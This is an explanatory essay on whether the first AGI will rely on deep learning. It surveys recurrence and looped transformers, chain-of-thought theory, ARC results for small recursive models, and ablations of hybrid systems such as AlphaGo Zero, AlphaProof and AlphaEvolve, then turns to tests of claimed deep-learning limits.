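Some tasks of this kind are easier. To tell whether a light is on after many flips of a switch, you only need to know whether the number of flips is odd or even, and a machine can count them in parallel. With the balls, the order of the swaps matters, and no comparable shortcut is known. Merrill and colleagues show that following chess moves can be just as hard if the record gives only each move's starting and ending squares. When they trained networks on a closely related problem, simple recurrent networks learned it with one layer, but transformers did not learn it with a fixed number of layers.

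The theoretical limit is less severe in practice than it may sound. Each pair of successive swaps can be combined into one rearrangement, then each pair of rearrangements into another, and so on. A million swaps therefore take only about 20 rounds, so a network with 100 layers may be deep enough if it learns the method in training. But complexity theorists doubt that every problem has such a shortcut, and working out what follows from a long set of if-then rules probably doesn't have one.

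### Writing out the steps

An LLM can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, instead of answering in a single pass. It produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. In the ball problem, it could write down the new arrangement after each swap and read it before handling the next swap, so the written text would serve the same purpose as hₜ.

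*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state" and calculates how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps. The results below assume standard conjectures, and n is the length of the input.

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit a fixed number of parallel stages |
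| About log n | Little more, if anything |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed set of states can solve, including the ball problem |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results in the two lower rows require a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention. Like Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem, they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that a very long chain may take too much computation to be practical. The basic result does not depend on unlimited precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that, even with finite precision, written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

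AGI probably needs a loop, because some problems take many more successive steps than others. But a transformer that writes out its reasoning already has one. These results therefore support recurrence in the broad sense, but they don't prove that AGI needs a recurrent network.

The remaining argument for an internal loop is mainly about efficiency. In a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token conveys at most 16 bits of information. If the model's internal state has 5,280 numbers at 16 bits each, it takes up 84,480 bits. Later tokens can still use stored calculations from earlier positions, but the top layer's output can return to the bottom layer only as a token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) consider this wasteful and suggest that spatial thinking and physical intuition may be hard to put into words.

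### Recurrent layers that train in parallel

State-space models bring back a running state without making training sequential. Their central rule closely resembles that of a recurrent network:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Aₜ and Bₜ are tables of numbers that may depend on the input. No squashing function comes between one state and the next, so the whole chain reduces to multiplications and additions that a computer can group and carry out in parallel. Squashing functions come later, between layers.

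This convenience comes with limits on what the models can compute. Merrill and colleagues proved that two state-space designs, S4 and Mamba, have much the same theoretical limits as transformers, and neither learned the permutation problem with a fixed number of layers. A small extension, in which the input chooses a table that can mix all the entries of the state, solved it with one layer. A running state alone therefore doesn't give a model the power of an older recurrent network, because how the model updates that state also matters. In 2024 the researchers did not know whether the extended version would be practical in large language models.

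Related layers have since entered widely used models. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, an October 2026 experiment, reports that 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, are Gated DeltaNet layers. These layers keep a running memory and update it as the text proceeds. They are attractive mainly because this memory does not grow with the length of the text. Their presence in a successful model shows that recurrence is useful, but it may be useful more for making models faster and cheaper to run than for adding an ability that attention lacks.

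### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer is recurrent in depth. It passes its internal state through the same layers several times before predicting the next token, so it can do more steps of calculation without more weights. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) traces the idea to the Universal Transformer, which applied a single layer repeatedly.

Geiping and colleagues built a looped model with 3.5 billion weights and trained it on about 800 billion tokens. Of its eight layers, two prepare the input, four form a block that repeats, and two turn the result into a prediction. With 32 repetitions, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of repetitions at random during training so that the finished model could run longer on harder problems.

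The first two training runs failed. In one, the model's internal states became the same for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state it received from the previous repetition, and it predicted text no better with 32 repetitions than with one. Both networks had a loop they could in principle have used, but they did not learn to use it during training. Changes to the starting weights, the learning rate and the way the layers scale their numbers led to a successful third run.

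The researchers also trained a twin model that passed through the central block only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved about 9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with about 2% for the twin. On SciQ, which depends more on remembering scientific facts, the scores were proportionally closer, at 81% and 73%. By the end of training, the looped model solved at least 35% of the GSM8K problems with 32 passes through the block, but none with one pass.

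These results show that the finished model relied on its loop, but not that looping is the best use of the computation, because the twin used far less. The researchers estimate that training the looped model took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion weights.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made a fairer comparison. They trained 116 models in which every token passed through 20 layers, some of them repeats in the looped versions. They then estimated the size of an ordinary model that would predict text equally well:

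effective size = N₁ + r^φ N₂

N₁ is the number of weights that the model uses once, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, and r is how many times the block runs. φ would be 1 if repeating a block helped as much as adding a new one, and 0 if repetition added nothing. The researchers measured φ at 0.46, so running a block four times helped as much as having about 1.9 separate blocks but took as much compute as four. One looped model with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary model with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

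This figure depends on the design of the loop. It fell to 0.38 when Schwethelm and colleagues sent the error back through only the last few repetitions, a shortcut that Geiping's team had used to save memory. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm's group added parallel streams of information between repetitions, though a repeated layer was still worth less than a new one.

Loops seem to help more with reasoning than with predicting text on average. A German team compared a 12-layer model whose layers could each repeat up to three times with an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. The looped model did 6.4% better on mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory*. Looping barely helped with everyday knowledge, which a model has to store in its weights. Both results come from small models, so they may change with scale.

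*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) claims a broader advantage at a larger scale. It reports that a model with 20 billion weights that runs each layer twice clearly outperformed an ordinary model with 30 billion when both were trained for the same time on the same hardware. Storing fewer layers freed memory, which let the processors work more efficiently, and the looped model performed about 42% more calculation per token in the same time. The result suggests that loops can be worthwhile on real hardware, but it does not contradict the finding that a repeated layer is worth less than a new one for the same amount of calculation.

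A model also seems to need some training with a loop before it can benefit much from one. Digisensus repeated some of the middle layers in two already trained Qwen models without retraining them. No setting improved their scores on a broad knowledge test by more than chance could explain, and some settings lowered them.

### Small recursive models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore laboratory Sapient published in June 2025, seemed to offer more striking evidence for recurrence. It has only 27 million weights, yet Sapient reported that it scored 41% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Two recurrent modules, a slow "planner" and a fast "worker", update a shared state. An outer loop then feeds the model's proposed answer back in for refinement.

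ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, but only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, even though it used less computation and nobody had tuned it for the task. The brain-inspired arrangement, which had attracted the most attention, therefore contributed little to HRM's performance.

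The outer loop mattered much more. One refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but answering in one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained without refinement. Recurrence thus helped the network learn a better solution, which it could often use without much looping.

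HRM also trained on the worked examples for the puzzles it would be tested on, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31%. The model identifies each puzzle by a code that must be in its training data, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training. HRM is therefore a poor guide to whether recurrence produces general intelligence.

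The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplified the approach to a single network with about 7 million weights. It repeatedly updates an answer and a separate internal state. ARC Prize reports that TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It did better than HRM even though it lacks HRM's planner and worker, which fits the earlier finding that refinement was the important part.

TRM's high score is impressive for a model with so few weights, but *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) points out that the original results did not separate the contribution of TRM's architecture from those of extra computation and assumptions suited to the puzzles. ARC Prize notes that small networks of this kind do their task-specific training at test time. This makes them specialists, so comparing their size with that of an LLM, which also has to store language and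 general knowledge, can easily mislead.

### Recurrence in leading models

Companies publish few details about the architecture of their most capable models, so public evidence is uneven. One clear case is GLM-5.4, the first flagship model that the Chinese company Z.ai built as a looped transformer. It runs 28 layers of an existing model, GLM-5, in two passes, and Z.ai trained it further instead of starting from scratch. Inc. Russia reports that the company's own tests showed the largest gains in mathematics, science and work with long texts.

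On some benchmarks, GLM-5.4 also wrote 10–14% fewer tokens while reasoning, because the loop did part of the work. Two passes are still a fixed number of layers, so the model needs written steps for problems that require more computation. Z.ai plans a much larger looped model next.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, placed a more radical change, "neuralese recurrence", in March 2027. A model with this recurrence sends the internal state from its last layer back to its first layer for more processing, instead of writing an intermediate result as text. In September 2026, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, announced in *The Specter Of Neuralese* on Astral Codex Ten that such recurrence had arrived, and asked whether it was exactly what *AI 2027* had described.

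If it was, that part of the forecast came true about six months early. But the arrival of the technique does not show that AGI needs it. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar models with and without the internal loop, giving the model without it equal computation for written reasoning. Developers could also keep the written loop even if the internal one was somewhat more efficient, because people can read a chain of thought, at least in principle, but cannot yet reliably interpret the thousands of numbers in an internal state.

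### The wager on transformers

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a wager on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will, and Rush bet against it.

Forecasters have favoured Frankle by very different margins. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98% in October 2025, with only 19 forecasters. Manifold's play-money market *Is attention all you need?* stood at 64% in April 2026. Some of the difference may come from doubt about how a judge would classify the new hybrids, such as Qwen3.8-27B, in which three-quarters of the layers keep a running memory.

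A separate market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, uses a more explicit test. It counts a model as a transformer if attention layers pass most of the information between tokens. Linear attention, a variant that needs less compute and can work with a running state, also counts. A looped transformer would usually pass this test, and many hybrids might. Frankle could therefore win even if recurrence played a large role.

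In February 2026, that market gave a 44% chance that the first AGI would be a transformer. The chance that it will contain deep learning could be higher, because other architectures also use deep learning. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Altman's bet that researchers will find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Transformers and LSTMs are both neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so another change of that kind would replace the transformer but not deep learning.

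## Measuring what deep learning contributes to today's most general systems

The forecast depends more on how much the best systems need neural networks than on which kind of network leads. Part of the evidence is the range of tasks those systems can do, and whether any system built without deep learning can do nearly as many. The rest comes from hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with other components, such as tree search or a proof checker. Researchers have switched off or weakened parts of several hybrids and measured how performance changed.

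### The range of tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models on practical tasks, records how long skilled people need for each task, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for its own Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which is roughly 200 times the horizon of GPT-4, released about three years earlier.

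A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can score, which leaves out much of the work people do. A correction to METR's method in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Two months later, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that. The test therefore can't show how much further later models have gone.

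Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Not every AI has taken the same tests, so Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI is. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The points mean nothing outside the index, and nobody knows what an AGI would score. The index is useful here because an AI can hardly lead it by excelling at only one kind of test.

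Epoch also runs FrontierMath, whose hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and, in June 2026, published a new Tier 4 with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of these (97.6%), and then solved the last. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model at launch would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

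Laboratories also estimate how much of their own research their models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure is weaker evidence than a test with fixed answers. In a more independent check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' results.

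LLMs hold all the top positions on these measures, and no system without deep learning comes close on any of them. This is partly because METR and Epoch set their tasks in written language, so a program that can't read the instructions can't start. Reading is a fair requirement for an AGI, but it means that the absence of other methods from the rankings doesn't show they are bad at every underlying skill. Chess programs were superhuman long before deep learning was applied to chess. However, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) points out, their builders had tuned them closely to chess, and adapting them to other problems took considerable human effort.

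### The first-step objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, distrusted records of this kind. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he argued that AI researchers repeatedly mistook success at a limited task for the first step on a continuous path to human intelligence. They then counted any improvement as progress, although nobody had shown that the path led there. He quoted his brother Stuart, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

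If this describes deep learning, its successes, like those of the old chess programs, should be impressive in one domain and hard to extend to another. Some fit this pattern. DeepMind used one learning method for Go, chess and shogi, but had to train a separate network for each game and supply the rules. LLMs fit it less well. In September 2026, the model that finished FrontierMath's hardest tier also had the highest score on an index of many different benchmarks, without a separate network for each subject. That is better evidence of generality than we have for any of the programs Dreyfus wrote about.

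It does not fully answer him. Most tasks in these measures are done on a computer, with clear instructions and a result that someone can check quickly. A model could improve at all of them and still lack something an AGI needs. Possible examples are the two rejected research projects and GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories in the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues.

Dreyfus's objection is usually an argument that deep learning is not enough for AGI, but his brother's comparison would also count against the claim that deep learning will be part of it, since nothing about climbing trees went into the rocket. Defending that claim requires showing that deep networks do something an AGI must do, and that other methods do it much worse. Hybrid systems are the best place to look for this evidence because they contain both deep networks and other methods.

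### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind presented in 2017, is the clearest case. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rated the program with and without its tree search.

The network takes in the board and the recent moves, and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, and the other is a value, an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore how the game might continue. It knows the rules perfectly, so it can calculate exactly which position follows from each move. At every position, it tries the move for which this sum is highest:

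Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. T is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position, and c controls how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 16 tries. It has tried move A 15 times, with an average value of 0.5, and the network gives it a probability of 0.6, so the sum is 0.65. It has tried move B once, with a value of 0.2 and a probability of 0.3, so the sum is 0.8. The search tries B next because it has barely examined B, even though A looks better so far. During training, the program ran 1,600 of these simulations before each move, taking about 0.4 seconds per move.

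The search also helps train the network. When the program plays against itself, the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search's choices more closely and its value estimates match the results of the games more closely. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

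Silver and colleagues then trained a larger version for 40 days. With search, it had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning. Without search, when the network played its most probable move, the rating was 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the full program would lose about one game in 200,000 to the network alone.

Even without search, the network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors. By the same formula, the network would win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan. But it could play this well only because it had learned from the search. Most of what the search contributed during training remains in the network's weights after the search is switched off, so the 2,130-point loss understates the search's total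 contribution.

Silver and colleagues did not publish the opposite test, of search without a network. Earlier programs give a rough idea of the result. They had reached a strong amateur level using tree search without a deep network, but they needed features of the game that people had written by hand. The researchers did test weaker networks, training four designs on the same games and joining each to the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of layer with a newer one added over 600 points, and combining its two networks into one added about 600 more. These changes to the network alone therefore added over half as many points as the whole search did.

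Go suits this combination unusually well because its rules are exact and every game has a clear winner. A program planning a business trip or calming an angry customer would have no perfect simulator to search with.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Google DeepMind applied a similar design to mathematics, where a program can't list every possible move. Its system, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A user proves a theorem in Lean by entering tactics, commands that transform the current goal or split it into smaller ones. Lean's kernel, a small trusted part of the software, checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step is faulty.

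*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the work between a transformer and a tree search. The transformer, which has 3 billion weights, reads the current goals, suggests several tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. The tree search tries the tactics in Lean and spends most of its time on the promising ones. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, a proof needs all of them, so the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest.

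The network first learned from ordinary code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had put into Lean, so an LLM translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal versions, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Even a wrong translation was useful, because it gave AlphaProof a definite statement to attempt. Lean checked each proof, and the network learned from the successes.

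For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can also continue training after it receives the question. An LLM writes many related problems, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practises on them before returning to the original. The researchers tested both search and this extra training on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The times below are averages over all the problems, using one of Google's AI chips.

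| Computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Search helps, but increasing it 360-fold added only about 11 percentage points. Extra training added more, though it used at least 100 times as much computation as the longest search. The table therefore can't show which would help more for the same amount of computation.

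Comparing versions of the network from different stages of training gives a better indication of its importance. The researchers kept the search method and Lean the same and changed only the network. The final version solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with just 300 simulations. Earlier, less trained versions did not reach that level even with vastly more search.

Hubert and colleagues never removed the network completely. Without it, the search would have no tactics to try unless people wrote another program to suggest them. Lean could still check proofs and solve some routine steps, since it includes automatic tactics for tasks such as linear arithmetic. A conventional theorem prover could do some of the searching, but the published results do not show how many of these problems it would solve.

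At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, each after two to three days of extra training. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and together they reached silver-medal level. Human experts translated the problems into Lean. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, an LLM guessed 500 possible answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong ones for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. Learned networks made the guesses at every stage, and Lean verified AlphaProof's final proofs.

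### AlphaEvolve and its predecessor

AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs, starting from a simple program and a scoring function that people supply (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). In each pass through its loop, the system puts some of its best programs so far into a prompt, an LLM suggests changes to the code, and the scoring function runs the new program. Good programs enter a database that supplies examples for the next prompt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection, with the LLM as the source of variation and the scoring function as the test of fitness.

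The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Its developers say this was the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result for about 75% and improved on it for about 20%.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. If p is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory, the rule gives the machine this score:

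−(p + m + m/p + p/m)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when p and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use both resources in proportion. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. An LLM designed this small program, which contains no neural network. Google preferred it to deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could understand and correct it more easily.

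Novikov and colleagues tested five weaker versions of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and two of them on a problem about packing spheres. One version always gave the LLM the original program instead of building on earlier successes. Another replaced the mix of larger and smaller LLMs with a single small one. The others removed background information from the prompt, stopped the system from improving its own prompts, or allowed it to change only one part of the program. Every version did worse than the full system. All of them still used an LLM, so the tests show that a better LLM helps but don't measure how well the system would do without one.

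*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports an experiment that replaced the LLM in FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, with random changes to the code. The task was to find the largest possible collection of number lists that obeyed certain rules, which contains 3,003 lists. FunSearch found the full collection in two of five runs with the LLM, after about two million programs. No run with random changes came within 240 lists of it, even after more than 50 million programs.

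The random version still did better than the developers had expected. With a shortfall of 240, a collection can still reach up to 92% of the full size, and the developers credited the evolutionary loop and the program outline that people had written in advance. FunSearch also failed to find the complete collection in all five runs without the loop and all five without the outline. The difference between two successes in five runs and none could easily be chance, but the average results were also worse, especially without the loop or the outline.

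The removal test allows for the best available substitute, and the random version had a lot of human help. The developers adjusted its list of possible changes so that it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and they still had to keep adding operations it lacked. So much of the LLM's contribution was to save people from working out which changes might be useful for each new problem.

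FunSearch's developers also compared it with a conventional solver, which searches systematically for values that satisfy a set of constraints. They ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without special help, the solver found the complete collection of 126 lists, but not the next larger one they tried. With constraints that mathematicians had worked out by hand, it reached 330. FunSearch reached 792 without special help, and 3,003 once the developers had limited the search to symmetrical collections, a pattern they noticed in its earlier results. These comparisons come from FunSearch's developers and cover one family of problems, but conventional solvers are well suited to that family, and FunSearch, which uses an LLM, still found larger collections.

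Outside researchers could not check AlphaEvolve at first because, as NYU reviewer Davis noted, nobody outside Google had access to it. Others then built open systems on the same principle. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that used a much smaller open LLM, with 30 billion weights, and slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's best result in two circle-packing problems. Only the full evolutionary system achieved this on the harder problem, while a simple version without the system's special features eventually caught up on the other, after more than twice as many attempts. The small LLM did worse than AlphaEvolve on hexagon-packing problems. Replacing it with Google's Gemini 2.5 recovered most of the difference in one case and much less in another, so the gains from a better LLM vary widely with the problem.

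These systems also depend on people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and working out how to score programs so that it reached valid solutions. If a program can earn a high score without solving the real problem, the evolutionary search will improve it in the wrong direction. A system that needs an expert to define success for each task is still far from general, however good its LLM is.

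### What surrounds the model in an agent

An LLM agent is the most general of today's hybrids. Its control code sends the model a task and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a command, such as a web search or a few lines of code. The control code runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The model's weights normally don't change as the agent works, so when the record gets too long, the agent may save notes in a memory file and read them later.

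These additions can make a large difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard control software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the record. The change in software added about 37 points with the same model. But the best model in March 2026 had scored only 0.5%, so better models had added about 62 points in six months.

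*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added a step in which a scientific programming agent looks for relevant research before it changes a program. In a circle-packing task, the best score was 2.735 without this step and 2.981 with it. In a task that involved predicting molecular properties, the starting score was 0.791, and the agent reached 0.797 without the step and 0.815 with it. The step uses an LLM more and also gives it access to human knowledge, so the tools alone don't account for the gain.

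In *CVEvolve* (2026), the agent can look at the data, write its own tests and draw charts before it proposes a program. Its best program had an error of 0.12 on new data, compared with 0.23 for an open version of AlphaEvolve that follows a fixed sequence of steps. The researchers think the agent's freedom is one likely reason for the difference, but they compared complete systems and did not change one feature at a time. If they are right, the agent did better partly because the control code left more decisions to the model.

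Without its model, an agent still has a working search engine, code interpreter and memory file, but nothing decides what to look up, what to write or when the task is finished. A programmer could write fixed instructions for one task, as in ordinary software. But replacing the model across all the tasks that agents now attempt would require another system that understands open-ended requests, and at present only deep networks do this well.

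People had already built a usable, though much weaker, substitute for AlphaGo Zero's network, but no such substitute exists for the LLM in a general agent. Among the systems that exist so far, the more general the hybrid, the more it loses when its network is removed.

### Who can claim the hybrids

Marcus considers these systems evidence for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit operations on symbols, such as logical rules or computer code. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he extended the claim to LLMs that write and run code while answering a question. In his view, companies that had promised to reach general intelligence by making networks larger ended up adding the symbolic tools he had recommended.

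He has a reasonable case, based on these measurements. AlphaGo Zero would have been a strong player without its search, but not a superhuman one. Without Lean, AlphaProof could not have reliably selected which of its millions of attempts to learn from. AlphaEvolve depends on a scoring function that doesn't reward plausible but wrong ideas. Anyone who predicted in 2012 that networks alone would do all this was wrong about these particular systems.

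Defenders of deep learning can reply that these systems get their generality from the neural network. Lean, for example, checks proofs but can't play Go. AlphaEvolve needs a new scoring function for each problem, but it uses the same LLMs to suggest changes for all of them. The kind of tree search used in AlphaGo Zero had existed since 2006 and had produced strong amateur Go programs, but no program that could write software or discuss history. When networks improved, the same kinds of symbolic tools became useful on many more problems.

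Marcus can show how much performance a system loses without its symbolic part, and his opponents can do the same for its neural network. Both can be right, because some of the performance depends on both parts and is therefore counted in both losses.

A more useful distinction is which part of the system controls the other. In AlphaGo Zero, search code written by people controls when the network is called. In an LLM agent, the network controls when code is run. This is similar to a mathematician using a calculator, which we don't usually describe as having a hybrid mind. AlphaEvolve is in between, because people designed its evolutionary loop but the LLM often writes new search programs inside it. Marcus's claim is therefore stronger for AlphaGo Zero than for an LLM that occasionally runs code.

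The balance can also change as networks improve. Hubert and colleagues wrote that the Olympiad had so far remained out of reach for LLMs, but this was out of date by the time their paper appeared. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that Gemini Deep Think, an LLM, had reached gold-medal level at that year's Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language and no translation into Lean. A proof checker, which had been central in 2024, was no longer necessary for that task, though it is still valuable for establishing that a proof is correct. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

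The sufficiency claim gains support if symbolic tools become less necessary as networks improve, while the component claim gains support if the best systems still need search, checkers and carefully written control code. Neither outcome would favour a first AGI without deep learning, because both sides describe systems that contain a deep network.

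## Testing claims that deep learning lacks something

The case that AGI needs more than deep learning usually starts with something that networks can't do. Many such claims are hard to judge as they stand. "Deep networks can't plan" might mean that no network planned well in 2016 or that none ever will, and a success in 2026 contradicts only the second version. A reader can make a claim testable in four steps:

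1. Rewrite it as a prediction, with a date, a task and a score that would refute it.
2. Find the published result that comes closest to the task, and check what help the system had.
3. Record whether the gap has closed, narrowed or stayed open.
4. If it closed or narrowed, record whether the cause was more deep learning (new training, a new architecture or greater scale) or an added part that is not a learned network.

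The cause of a gap matters. If only an added part can close it, the gap counts against the claim that deep learning is sufficient for AGI. It favours an AGI without deep learning only if that part can do the task without any neural network.

The first step needs care because the rewritten claim can be stronger than the original. Marcus put "thus far" in the headings of nine of his ten concerns, so he was mostly describing the networks of the time. He did make one forecast, though. He thought networks' failure to generalise beyond their training examples was the main reason to look for other kinds of solution on the way to AGI.

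Rohrer judged networks only by what they could do, with human performance as the threshold, and named four weaknesses. On switching context, he doubted that a self-driving car trained in the United States could adapt to Britain after a five-minute lesson. On planning, he observed that Atari-playing networks did badly at games that required a series of actions, and that the planning in Go programs came from tree search. On generalization, he thought that networks could find a pattern anywhere in a picture but could not connect things that looked different but were alike in some other way. On adaptation, he wanted people and machines to be tested on completely new tasks after the same amount of practice.

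### Combining familiar parts

Marcus's worry about generalisation goes back to an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, but used only even numbers for training. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, and adding layers did not help. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the correct last digit was 0 in every training example. The networks kept outputting 0 for that digit when given odd numbers, turning 1111 (15) into 1110 (14).

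Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found a similar weakness in recurrent networks, in work released in 2017 and published in 2018 as *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial language. The network has to translate each command into actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP.

The results depended on which commands Lake and Baroni held back for testing. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. In a harder version, the training commands included "jump" only by itself, but included the other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". Anyone who understood "jump" and "walk twice" would understand "jump twice", yet the best network translated only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands correctly. In a third version, the training commands required at most 22 actions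 and the test commands required 24 to 48. The best network translated 20.8% of those test commands correctly.

Stated as a prediction, the claim is that no ordinary network will pass the "jump" test unless its designers build in symbolic rules. Lake and Baroni refuted this themselves in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, October 2023). They used a small standard transformer and changed only how they trained it.

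In each training episode, the network received a few examples from a new miniature language, followed by an instruction it had not seen. The meanings of the words changed from one episode to the next, so the network could reduce its error only by working out each word's meaning from the examples and combining the words correctly. On a test with invented words, it got about 82% of the answers right, compared with 81% for 25 human volunteers, and it made some of the same kinds of mistake. It also got over 99% of SCAN's "jump" commands right.

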